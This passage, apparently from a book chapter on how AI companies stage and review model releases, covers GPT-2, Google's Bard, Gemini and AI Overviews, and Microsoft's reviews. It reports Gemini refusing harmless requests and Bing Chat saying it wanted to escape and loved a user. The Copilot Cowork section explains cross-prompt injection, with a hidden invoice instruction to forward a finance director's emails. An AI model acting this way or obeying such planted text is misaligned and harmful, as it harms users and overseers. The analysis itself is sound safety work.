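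Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and later headed OpenAI's policy research, rejected the company's 2025 explanation that its "outsized caution" over GPT-2 came from expecting a sudden leap in AI. He said that the incremental release foreshadowed iterative deployment and had nothing to do with such an expectation (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He feared that, under the new account, the company would slow down only if it had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". His description fits the release from May onwards better than the February announcement, which included no further steps.

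GPT-2 was also an easy test of staged release. No finding led OpenAI to stop or reverse a step, so the episode isn't evidence of whether OpenAI would have done so under commercial pressure. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that learning from deployment works best when models appear often and change little. GPT-2's versions came close to this because they shared a design and each had two to three times as many parameters as the last.

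### From model size to user

A model's size turned out to be an incomplete guide to its risk. OpenAI had imagined what an organisation as skilled as itself might do with GPT-2, but Clark observes that misuse spread when products such as ChatGPT made the technology simple to use. A small model with a chat interface can reach more people who would misuse it than a large model that only programmers can run.

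OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size because it could not choose who downloaded the weights. In 2020 it offered outside developers GPT-3, a much larger successor, through an API. An API lets customers' software send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers. A company that hosts its model this way can offer its most capable version from the start and add users in groups. It can also monitor requests and suspend accounts. OpenAI had already staged access by user on a small scale with GPT-2, when it gave some partners the larger versions early.

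Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, named this approach structured access. The developer lets people use a model without giving them the model itself. It limits what they can do and stops them from evading the limits by modifying or copying the system. Both are easier when the developer hosts the model, because the weights stay on its servers.

Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, placed the options for releasing a model on a scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

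| Level of access | What people outside the company can do |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing |
| Gradual or staged | Use successive versions as the developer releases them |
| Hosted | Use the model through the developer's own website or app |
| Cloud or API | Connect their own software to it |
| Downloadable | Run and modify the model on their own machines |
| Fully open | Also examine the data and code behind it |

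The more open the release, the more thoroughly outsiders can study a system and the less control the developer has over misuse. Staged release is a way of moving between the other levels. For most of 2019, the public could download the smaller versions of GPT-2 but had no access to the largest. Staged release also depends on good security. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days later.

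The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that the industry largely stopped staging releases by model size and instead tested models, added safeguards and released them. It quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who said in 2019 that staging was not particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate but might set a precedent. Anthropic returned to withholding in 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview at first only to selected organisations, a form of trusted access.

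Releasing a model to selected users first gives the company power over its critics, because testers who publish unflattering results may fear losing access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Hosted models also don't meet every customer's needs. In April 2025 OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced plans for the company's first open language model since GPT-2. In the statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), he said some customers wanted to run models on their own premises and keep full control of their data.

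## Google's AI Principles reviews, from Bard to Gemini 3

Google runs its chatbots on its own servers, so it can admit users in groups and withdraw a feature that goes wrong, which OpenAI could not do with the copies of GPT-2 that people had downloaded. Before a launch, Google also checks the product against its AI Principles, a set of commitments it published in 2018. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) describes this process as "risk-based, principles-driven" and says it can involve a gradual launch with rigorous testing. Even so, a Google product that made pictures of people and another that answered search queries both failed in public in the first half of 2024.

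### What the Principles require

The Principles set seven objectives. Google's AI should benefit society, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, undergo safety testing, remain under human direction and control, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and serve only uses that fit these aims. Google also listed four kinds of AI it would not build: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose violates international law and human rights.

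Most of these commitments require reviewers to weigh trade-offs. Google goes ahead when it believes the likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks. Even its rule against overall harm allows a risky product if the benefits substantially outweigh the danger. The rule on weapons leaves less room for judgment, because a reviewer only has to decide whether the product is a weapon.

The objectives can also conflict. Lookout, a Google app for blind people and people with low vision, describes photographs. Users may want to know whether a person is a man or a woman, but a guess based on appearance can be wrong or rest on a stereotype. After several rounds of feedback from blind users and from trans and non-binary people, the team left gender out of the captions and let the app guess when a user asks. Google admits that the app will still make mistakes, and that blind users still have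 to request details that sighted people get without effort.

Reviewers handled a riskier product, Universal Dubbing, by limiting who could use it. The service alters the speaker's lips in a video to match a dubbed soundtrack, and the same technique could produce convincing deepfakes (fabricated videos of real people). Research with the University of Arizona found that non-native English speakers learned the language faster from realistically dubbed videos. Reviewers approved the project on that evidence, but only for research and education. Google later expanded it to authorised partners, a form of trusted access.

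### More than 500 reviews in a year

Google says it reviews every generative AI project. In 2023 it carried out more than 500 AI Principles reviews, over twice as many as the year before. Most dealt with turning research models into products and features. Reviewers assess an early design against the law, expected legislation, technical standards and the Principles, while other staff run safety tests and the usual privacy and security checks.

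Large applications get particular attention in areas such as health, finance, education, employment, government, biometrics, wearable devices, and content ranking or recommendation. The list roughly sorts products by risk, based on their subject and scale. It is less useful for a general chatbot, because a single conversation can cover both homework and chest pain.

Reviewers then match each risk to safeguards, partly from a catalogue of problems that earlier reviews had turned up. Google's 2023 report gives examples.

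| Risk | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Bard, Google's chatbot, invents facts | Warnings, feedback buttons and a "Google it" button for checking answers |
| Users mistake Bard for a person | Limits on personal pronouns and on claims to be human |
| AI images pass for photographs | Filters, labels and hidden watermarks |
| AI search answers show teenagers harmful material | Stronger limits on topics such as bullying and illegal substances |

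A catalogue like this saves time because some problems recur, such as the invented facts that nearly every chatbot produces, but it has no safeguards for harms that nobody has listed. The figure of 500 reviews measures workload. It doesn't show how many products reviewers stopped or how much time they spent on each. Google says it releases public products only after teams have added the safeguards that reviewers recommended or required for launch.

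### Bard's route to Europe

Google released Bard in a phased rollout that took about five months.

| Date in 2023 | Who could use Bard | What Google wanted before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Testers chosen by Google | Feedback on quality, safety and factual accuracy |
| 21 March | People in the US and UK who joined a waitlist | Feedback from a larger group |
| 10 May | People in more than 180 countries and territories, with no waitlist | For the EU, an answer to the privacy regulator's questions |
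| 13 July | People in the EU and Brazil as well, in over 40 languages | |

Google started with a small version of its LaMDA model. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023) that the smaller model needed less computing power, so Google could serve more users and collect more feedback. Fortune (2023) reported that Google would not say how many people it would admit from the waitlist, so outsiders couldn't tell how gradual the release was.

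In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) acknowledged the chatbot's faults and showed it giving the wrong scientific name for a houseplant. Google also capped the number of exchanges in each conversation to keep Bard on topic. By the time it dropped the waitlist in May, Google had moved Bard to PaLM 2, which Hsiao (2023), in *What's ahead for Bard*, described as "far more capable". Much of the feedback from the first three months therefore concerned a weaker model than the one Google then offered to most of the world.

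Some employees had opposed the launch. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that one told colleagues Bard was "worse than useless" and asked that Google not release it. Bloomberg News reported that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, overruled a staff risk evaluation that found Bard was not ready and could cause harm. According to InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a "Pathological Liar"*, Gennai replied that senior leaders from other groups also took part in the decision. HR Reporter's *Google workers question ethics of Bard chatbot* adds that, by one employee's account, leaders thought the public might forgive the faults of products labelled "experiments".

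The account of the overruled evaluation comes from unnamed sources. If it is right, the reviewers found the risk and their superiors chose to accept it. Senior approvers may have good reasons to do that, but this launch came while Google was trying to catch up with ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing. Calling Bard an experiment may have made users more careful, but it didn't reduce the number of wrong answers.

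The longest delay came from outside the company. 9to5Google's *Google Bard isn't available in any European Union countries and Canada* (2023) noted that Google gave no official reason in May for leaving out the EU and Canada. Google told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises it because its European headquarters is in Dublin, that it planned to launch in the EU in June. The commission sent detailed questions, and Google paused the launch. Silicon Republic quoted deputy commissioner Graham Doyle as saying in mid-June that the commission had not yet seen a data protection impact assessment, which sets out how a company's use of personal data could harm people.

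Google launched Bard in the EU a month later. According to The Irish Times (2023), the company had added clearer notices about how it uses and stores data, let users opt out of having their conversations reviewed, and agreed to report to the commission after three months. In Britain, the data protection regulator, the ICO (2023), asked Google for its impact assessments on 15 June, almost three months after Bard launched there.

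The Irish regulator's questions were about privacy, so the delay didn't make Bard's answers more accurate. It also left some privacy questions unsettled, and in September 2024 the Data Protection Commission (2024) opened an inquiry into whether Google should have carried out an impact assessment before using Europeans' data to develop PaLM 2.

When Google changed Bard's model again in December 2023, it also released the update in phases. It first added a version of its new Gemini Pro model to Bard in English in over 170 countries and territories, and again planned to add Europe later.

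### Gemini's pictures of people

In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to the Gemini app, formerly Bard. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complaining that the app refused to draw white people, as Gizmodo Australia (2024) reported. Google stopped the app from generating images of people on 22 February.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a Google senior vice president, gave two causes for the image feature's errors on the company's behalf. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not always produce one ethnicity, but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those set in a particular historical period. Second, the model had over time become far more cautious than Google intended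 and refused harmless requests.

In 2023, Google's reviewers had considered realistic AI-generated pictures of people. They weighed the risk of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefit to small businesses and creators who need good images, and agreed to make the technology available with strict testing and filters. Google's account of that discussion doesn't mention historical accuracy or unjustified refusals.

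The filters could not have made up for the omission, because they detect forbidden content, such as sexual images, and a picture of a Black Viking contains none. The picture is wrong only in relation to the request, so a tester has to compare the two. Testers can also easily miss refusals if they only count harmful pictures, because an app that refuses to draw anyone produces none.

Both faults came from safeguards, one against bias and the other against harmful content, so reviewers also needed to check how the safeguards affected ordinary requests.

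Such a test would have taken little work. Testers could have written some prompts that leave ethnicity open, some that specify it and some where history settles it, then compared the pictures and refusals. Raghavan gives "a Black teacher" and "a white veterinarian" as requests that the app should simply follow. If even one in ten pictures of Vikings had been wrong, 50 attempts would have had a 99.5% chance of producing at least one error. The rule of three limits what testers can learn about rare failures, but this failure was probably common among requests that nobody had thought to try. It is harder to judge whether testers could have caught the growing caution, because only monitoring could have caught it if it developed after the last test before launch.

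Pichai called the responses "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff, which NPR reviewed and Michigan Public (2024) reported. He promised structural changes, better launch processes, more thorough evaluation and red teaming. When Google let Gemini generate pictures of people again later in 2024, it began with a limited group of paying subscribers.

### Why a year of trials missed the rocks and glue

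AI Overviews are language-model summaries that appear above Google's ordinary search results. Google tested the feature, then called Search Generative Experience, for a year with people who opted in. It expanded the trial from the United States to more than 120 countries and territories, and most feedback was positive. In May 2024, Google launched AI Overviews for everyone in the US. Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon* reported that Google expected to reach hundreds of millions of people by the following week.

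Within days users were sharing absurd answers. One recommended glue to keep cheese on pizza, and another gave advice in response to the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Google's post *AI Overviews*, published at the end of the month, explained the errors. Very few serious web pages discuss eating rocks, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject, and the system summarised it accurately. The glue suggestion came from a discussion forum.

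Before launch, Google had used red teaming, samples of typical queries and tests on a share of live search traffic. The question about rocks wasn't a typical query, since practically nobody had asked it before the screenshots spread. If people ask a particular odd question once in every 100 million searches, a trial of 10 million searches has about a 10% chance of including it. A service that handles 3 billion searches a day would receive it about 30 times a day. Because people ask a great many odd questions, some are bound to produce bad answers soon after a full launch.

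The launch also changed what people typed. Volunteers in a trial mostly want to find something out, but after the launch users could get attention by finding a ridiculous answer, and Google saw nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce one. The forecasts described earlier assume that later questions come from the same mix as the test questions, and here the mix changed very quickly. Red teamers could have anticipated some of this by collecting well-known joke answers from the web and testing the questions that match them.

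Google's measure of quality probably also hid the problem. Google had built AI Overviews to show only information backed by top web results, and its tests found them about as accurate as featured snippets, the extracts it already displayed above some results. The fault in the answer about rocks came from the web page behind it, so a check that compares an answer with its source would miss it. An average accuracy score also gives little weight to a rare answer, however dangerous or silly.

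The trial had also tested a somewhat different product. 9to5Google (2024) observed that AI answers appeared less often after the launch than in the early trial. Showing fewer answers should have reduced errors, but it also made the trial's results a less reliable guide to the final version.

Google kept AI Overviews running and made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire, relied less on forum posts where they could mislead, and stopped showing summaries for some kinds of query where they had not helped. It also tightened the rules for health questions. These changes apply to whole groups of queries, so they should prevent some failures that nobody has reported yet.

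Google pointed out that many of the worst screenshots were fakes, and that it had never shown the answers about leaving dogs in cars or smoking while pregnant. It also found a violation of its content policies on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene material, so it leaves out false answers that don't break a content policy. It also counts a question typed a million times only once, so it doesn't show how many people saw a bad answer.

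A slower final step might have helped. Google could have opened the feature to a random 1% of US users, announced the test and waited for people to try to break it. They would have found many of the same faults while the other 99% still saw ordinary results.

### The 2025 revision

In February 2025, Google replaced the seven objectives in its AI Principles with three themes (bold innovation, responsible development, and collaborative progress) and removed the list of AI it would not build, including the entries on weapons and surveillance. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), published the same month, says the core test is still whether the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks.

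Under the 2018 text, a reviewer could reject a weapon without estimating its benefits. Under the revised Principles, the reviewer has to weigh a weapon's benefits against its risks, as with any other product, and can refuse a valuable contract only by showing that the benefits don't justify the risks. The change doesn't prove that Google has built a weapon. Google has other rules, including a policy on what customers may not do with its AI, but that policy doesn't limit what Google itself develops.

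The same report describes the launch process in more detail than the 2023 one. A risk assessment before launch identifies products whose risks are serious or new enough to need special tests. Executives with expertise in responsible AI then review the test results, safeguards and remaining risks, and decide whether to launch. According to the report, Google often releases products in phases, starting with its own staff, then outside testers, then a small share of users, and then more countries and languages. Products for people under 18 need further tests and safeguards.

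### Gemini 3 and the two reviews

By February 2026, Google reviewed models separately from the products built on them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, approves model releases. Products go through a central review by risk experts, and some also go to a forum for their type of application. A council of senior managers and Alphabet board members advises on the long-term effects of more advanced AI.

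Testers who examined only the underlying models for dangerous capabilities would probably have missed both failures of 2024, so products need their own review. The central review may also help teams learn from each other's mistakes, but only if reviewers turn each incident into a test for later products.

Google expands its models and products gradually by language and region, to allow time for safety work in each. This makes sense because a filter that detects a threat in English may miss it in Tamil. The approach offers less protection against faults like the one with AI Overviews, which appeared in English in Google's home market. In late 2026, Google also limited the first release of Gemini 4 Argon to selected users.

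Google's main red team for harmful content completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. The previous year's report put the team's total at over 150. The exercises covered text, audio, images, video and AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping on a user's behalf. An agent tested on the real internet could place a real order or damage someone's website, so Google built a sandbox that imitates online services. Google is testing more, but one exercise may be much larger than another, and a hundred exercises on familiar attacks would not have revealed that Gemini generated historically inaccurate images of Vikings.

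Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025, went through what the company calls its most comprehensive set of safety evaluations so far. Google reports that the model was less prone to flattering users, better at resisting instructions hidden in web pages or documents, and better protected against use in cyberattacks. These are improvements over earlier Google models, so they don't show that the remaining risk was low.

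Google also tested Gemini 3 under its frontier safety framework, which sets "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model could cause severe harm if it had no safeguards. The latest version of the framework added a level for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs or behaviour in direct conversation. Google published its results and its reasons for judging the model safe to release.

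The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had early access to the model, and Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode assessed it independently. These outside testers could look for faults that Google's own staff had missed, as staff had with the pictures of people. Google still decided whether to release the model.

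## Microsoft's pre-release reviews

Microsoft reported nearly 2,500 AI reviews for a single year in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, published on 1 September 2026. Google reported more than 500 for 2023, though the two companies may count different things. Microsoft's reviewers use the Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook that dates from 2019. It turns six principles (fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability) into requirements for product teams.

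More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite the Standard in the past year. It now has core requirements, which apply to every model, platform service or application, and scenario requirements, which apply only to certain kinds of product. A chatbot that remembers its users, for example, falls under a new Sensitive Interactions Policy, which requires developers to limit human-like behaviour, help users avoid emotional entanglement and provide stronger safeguards for young people. This structure lets Microsoft add rules for a new kind of product without rewriting the rest.

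### From intake questions to a Sensitive Uses review

Software uses an employee's answers to the intake questions to assess a product's risk level and select the requirements that apply. This saves experts' time, but a wrong answer could leave a risky product with too few requirements before any expert has looked at it. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to catch such mistakes. It doesn't say how often the checks changed a product's risk level or requirements, which would be a good measure of how well the questions work.

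A product needs a further check, called a Sensitive Uses review, if its foreseeable use or misuse meets any of three criteria.

| What the product could do | Microsoft's example |
|---|---|
| Have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities | A system that decides who gets priority for healthcare |
| Cause significant physical or psychological injury | Safety alerts in a factory |
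| Restrict or undermine human rights | Computer vision in public places, which could deter people from assembling |

These criteria concern a product's effects on people, so they would cover a simple program that ranks patients but probably not a very advanced one that writes poems. They also include misuse, so they can cover a product with a harmless purpose if someone on the team anticipates how it could be misused.

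Staff from Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI advise the product team during the review. A separate programme, started in 2025, gives early guidance on capabilities that the formal rules may not yet cover, such as agents that operate a computer by themselves. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) also mentions "restricted uses", for which the office limits development or deployment.

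### Who oversees the reviews and who does the testing

A committee of Microsoft's board oversees the programme. Below it, the Responsible AI Council meets senior leaders every quarter. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the council, whose members are vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business. Each division has its own responsible AI leads, and "champions" in the product groups help colleagues apply the Standard. The Office of Responsible AI sets company-wide policy and reviews sensitive cases, according to Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*.

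Many of these people work in the divisions that want to launch the products. They know the products well but may share their colleagues' eagerness to release them. The central office and the board committee are less exposed to that pressure.

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which is independent of the product groups, tests high-risk models and products. Developers generally red-team the rest themselves, and reviewers check the results before launch. NIST advises against letting developers red-team their own models, and Microsoft follows that advice mainly for the models and products it rates as high risk. If the intake process underrates a product's risk, the product doesn't get independent red teaming.

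### A year of reviews

Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews from July 2025 to June 2026, or about ten every working day. Over the same period, teams submitted more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases, almost a quarter of the roughly 1,900 submitted since 2019.

More than 30% of the Sensitive Uses cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous features. In one summary, however, Microsoft applies that figure to all 2,500 reviews, which would mean about 750 launches rather than about 140, so the number of agents under review is uncertain. Nearly 30% of the Sensitive Uses cases, or about 135, were systems that Microsoft built for particular customers. Of those, roughly 28 were in healthcare and life sciences and 14 in financial services.

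The AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Even if each had covered a different launch, together they would have covered only about 4% of the launches reviewed in a year. One operation on a model can benefit many products that use it, but most launches must still depend heavily on tests by their own teams.

Microsoft's chapter on releases doesn't say how many launches reviewers refused or delayed. The company has said that it declined to build and deploy some AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. A low refusal rate could mean that reviewers are lenient, or that teams know the rules and fix their products before review. Outsiders would also need to know how often reviewers demanded changes, and what those changes were, to tell which explanation is right.

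### MAI-Image: five tests and a stricter filter

Microsoft launched two models that produce pictures from written descriptions, MAI-Image-1 in autumn 2025 and MAI-Image-2 in spring 2026. The developers were most concerned about explicit violence, nudity and child safety. They began by filtering harmful material, including child sexual abuse images, out of the training data, which made the models less likely to learn to produce it. They then tested MAI-Image-1 in five steps.

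| Step | What the team tested | What it found or changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The raw model, using harmful prompts and jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around safeguards) | The model produced some harmful images |
| 2 | The model with filters on both prompts and pictures | The filters worked well overall but missed some unusual cases |
| 3 | The filtered model, using Microsoft's own collection of hostile prompts | A few pictures needed a closer look, so the team added more detectors |
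| 4 | The improved filters, on a public benchmark | The filters blocked more images, and the remaining cases were highly ambiguous |
| 5 | Child safety in particular | Children could appear when a prompt only implied them, so the team made the filter stricter |

Testing the raw model first shows the team what could get through if a filter fails. Comparing the results with those from later steps also gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards help.

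In the fifth step, the team found that a prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children that the user had not asked for, so it changed the sensitivity threshold, the score at which the software blocks a request or picture. A stricter threshold blocks more harmful pictures but also more harmless ones. For example, if 10 of every 100,000 pictures are harmful, the old setting might catch 8 of them and block 100 harmless ones, while a stricter setting might catch 9 and block 1,000 harmless ones. Catching one more harmful picture would then mean 900 more mistaken refusals. A company might accept that trade-off for child abuse images but not for cartoon violence.

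Microsoft accepted some false positives in this case because the risk was serious. It doesn't say how many, so a parent making a birthday invitation can't tell how often the filter will block a harmless request. Google's Gemini came to refuse harmless requests, which is a reason to count such mistakes before and after launch.

For MAI-Image-2, the team kept the same basic safeguards and examined more than 2,000 generated images by hand. Very few looked potentially harmful, and those were ambiguous, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. The filters blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children. Further tests produced the ambiguous images only occasionally. The team attributed this to random variation and rated the model's risk as low.

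If none of 2,000 images was clearly harmful, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the rate of such images, or 1,500 in every million. Microsoft also ran large-scale automated tests but doesn't publish the results. Random failures are still a concern because they will recur as more people use the product, and they are harder to prevent than consistent ones, which a team can stop by blocking the prompt.

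Microsoft ran further tests and again tightened the filters for images involving children before it offered MAI-Image-2 as a public preview on Foundry, its developer platform. Bing Image Creator, the consumer product, has its own safeguards, including software that checks each image after the model generates it.

### Copilot Cowork: when an email contains orders

Copilot Cowork is an AI agent for Microsoft 365, the company's workplace software. A user might ask it to email a report to a client or rearrange a week of meetings. Because it can act on the user's behalf, it had to go through a Sensitive Uses review. The reviewers and the AI Red Team listed jailbreaks, harmful content, mistakes and cross-prompt injection as the main risks.

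In a cross-prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, a fake invoice might contain an instruction in white text to forward the finance director's last ten emails. The model receives both the user's request and the invoice as text, and it may process the hidden instruction as part of its task.

Cowork asks the user to approve every action that sends or changes content, unless the user gave permission for it in the original instructions. It can access only what the user can already access, and it warns the user when it detects a possible prompt injection. It refuses to assess individual employees' performance.

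The approval step protects users who read what they approve, but someone who clicks "yes" forty times a day may soon stop reading. The exception for earlier permission leaves another gap, because a user who writes "answer all the supplier emails and send the replies" has given permission before Cowork opens the email that contains the attack. Restricting Cowork to the user's own access prevents an attacker from reaching the whole company through a junior employee, but it helps much less if the victim has broad access, as a finance director might.

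Microsoft says its tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to these risks without a loss of performance. It doesn't say what it compared Cowork with or how many attacks succeeded. The success rate matters because an attacker can easily try again. If an agent resists 99% of injections, about ten of every thousand malicious emails would still succeed.

Microsoft released Cowork in late March 2026 to customers in its Frontier programme, which offers early access to new features, and made it generally available in June. Microsoft says the interval limited exposure while it collected feedback and checked that the safeguards worked. It doesn't say how many people used the early version or describe any problems they found, so it is unclear whether the June date depended on the results or was set in advance. A preview without injection attacks would also be weak evidence that Cowork can resist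 them, since attackers can wait for the full launch.

A fault elsewhere in Copilot shows why Microsoft also needs good records after release. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the audit log that customers rely on. A second logging system had recorded the activity, which gave Microsoft a much stronger basis for judging whether anyone had used the fault to harm customers. Microsoft searched more than 90 million log entries, found no evidence that anyone had, and repaired the audit log.

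### Copilot Health: 250 clinicians and a narrow first release

People ask more than 50 million health questions a day across Microsoft's consumer products. Copilot Health gives them a separate place for these questions and lets them add medical records and data from wearable devices. The reviewers focused on the risks that answers would be based on unreliable sources and that the chatbot would answer before it had enough information about the user.

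To reduce the first risk, the team used a published framework from the US National Academy of Medicine to identify credible sources. The product also displays short Harvard Health articles for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. These measures should prevent errors like those Google's AI Overviews made when it accurately repeated a bad web page. To reduce the second risk, the team had the chatbot ask follow-up questions, such as how long a symptom has lasted and how severe it is.

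Clinical and safety experts helped design large automated tests, and red teamers looked for unusual failures. Members of the public and more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries judged the product's clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety.

That is a large panel, but Microsoft publishes few results from it. If each clinician read 5 replies, the panel read about 1,250, enough to find common faults. It could also have found fairly rare ones if each clinician read 500, for a total of about 125,000. The most useful figure would be how often Copilot Health failed to recommend urgent care when clinicians thought it necessary.

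In May 2026 Microsoft opened Copilot Health to selected US users aged 18 and over. It chose that group to match the participants in its pre-release user research. By the same reasoning, Microsoft would need new research before offering the product to teenagers or in countries with different health systems.

### Bing Chat's first two weeks

Microsoft unveiled Bing Chat, a chatbot in its search engine, on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited group. Mollman (2023) reported that a two-hour conversation with it left the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose "deeply unsettled". According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot told him that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him.

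In response, Microsoft called the product a work in progress and the first week a learning experience, as ThePrint's *Microsoft defends new Bing, says AI chatbot is work in progress* reported. It limited each conversation to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. On 22 February, less than a week after making major fixes, it began bringing the chatbot to smartphones (O'Brien, 2023, *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I*).

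Microsoft (2023) gave a longer account in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn. The company said it had tested the model with OpenAI and put the finished application through many rounds of red teaming, with some testers posing as attackers and others using the chatbot as ordinary customers would. It also said it had released the product in steps so that it could deal with new problems before giving more people access, and had limited the length of conversations to prevent "conversational drift".

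Drift of this kind is easy to miss in testing. A chatbot's earlier replies become part of the text from which it produces the next one, so one odd reply can lead to a stranger one. Testers who try a thousand separate questions may never encounter the problem, and two-hour conversations take a lot of staff time to run and read. A second AI model can now simulate the user, so long tests take much less staff time.

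Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended the early release by saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*). The preview exposed the fault while access was still limited, and Microsoft acted within days. But his argument is strongest for faults that nobody could reasonably have known about. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" replies before the launch. There had also been a complaint from India.

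### The test in India and the safety board

A user in India complained about a Bing chatbot called Sydney in November 2022, three months before the public launch of the new Bing. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of that product. In a statement to Semafor, it said it had been testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India since late 2020, and that the lessons had informed its work on the preview. If so, Microsoft either missed the complaint or didn't treat it as a reason to test long conversations more thoroughly.

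People later disputed which model Microsoft had used in India and who had approved the test. In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI had set up procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board. The companies agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Staff from both companies prepared documents for the board on the model's risks, tests and safeguards. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the product, since an application can add safeguards that the model lacks.

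In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had been told that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports of strange behaviour and did nothing to stop the wider launch. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this, saying that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release based on GPT-4 in early 2023. Both accounts appear in a *New York Times* article reprinted by the NZ Herald.

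Microsoft has since changed its position and confirmed that it tested GPT-4 in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The article summarises an investigation that *The New Yorker* published in April 2026. The magazine reported that Microsoft ran the test through Bing, against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the board.

Microsoft's earlier statements about the chatbot do not settle the matter. In February 2023 Jordi Ribas, who led work on Bing and AI, said the company had tried a prototype in India and found GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, too inaccurate for search (Arab News' *Is Bing too belligerent?*). Microsoft could have tested several models in India over two years, so what it said about one trial may not apply to another.

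If nobody submitted the GPT-4 test to the board, stricter review standards would have made no difference. A company can reduce the risk of a launch skipping review by setting up its servers to block users' requests to any model without a recorded approval. It also needs to treat any trial with members of the public as a release, regardless of the trial's size or what the team calls it.

### Recall, before and after the redesign

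Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a feature of a new line of Windows computers. It would save a picture of the screen every few seconds and let the owner search the pictures in everyday language, for example to find a recipe seen the week before. Microsoft stressed that the pictures would stay on the computer.

Security researchers who obtained early versions, including Kevin Beaumont, found that this offered little protection against malicious software on the same computer. Recall extracted the text from its pictures and stored it in a database that such software could read. A thief could take passwords and bank statements that Recall might have saved over several months, rather than waiting for the victim to type or open them.

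On 7 June Microsoft said that Recall would stay off unless users turned it on, and that they would have to confirm their identity with a face scan, fingerprint or PIN. On 13 June, five days before the planned launch, it withdrew the feature from the new computers. Microsoft said it wanted feedback from the Windows Insider Program, whose members volunteer to test unfinished versions of Windows, to make sure Recall met its standards for quality and security.

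In September 2024 David Weston, a Microsoft vice president for security, described the redesigned Recall, which encrypted its pictures, processed them in a protected part of the computer's memory, and let users remove the feature completely. Weston said that Microsoft's security team had spent months trying to break in, that an outside company had tested the design, and that staff had completed the impact assessment required by the Responsible AI Standard. Volunteers received Recall in November, and Microsoft began its general release in April 2025, eleven months after the announcement.

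Tests of the AI model would not have found the original flaw, because Recall could have answered every search perfectly and still left the database open to thieves. To find it, reviewers had to examine how the product stored its data. This is ordinary security work, and it is probably easier to overlook when the AI is the new and interesting part.

Microsoft announced Recall about a month before its planned launch, which gave outsiders time to examine it while the company could still change its plans. The volunteers who later tested it knew what they were using and where to report problems. According to *The New Yorker*, Bing users in India did not know they were testing GPT-4, so they had no particular reason to report its odd replies.

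## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

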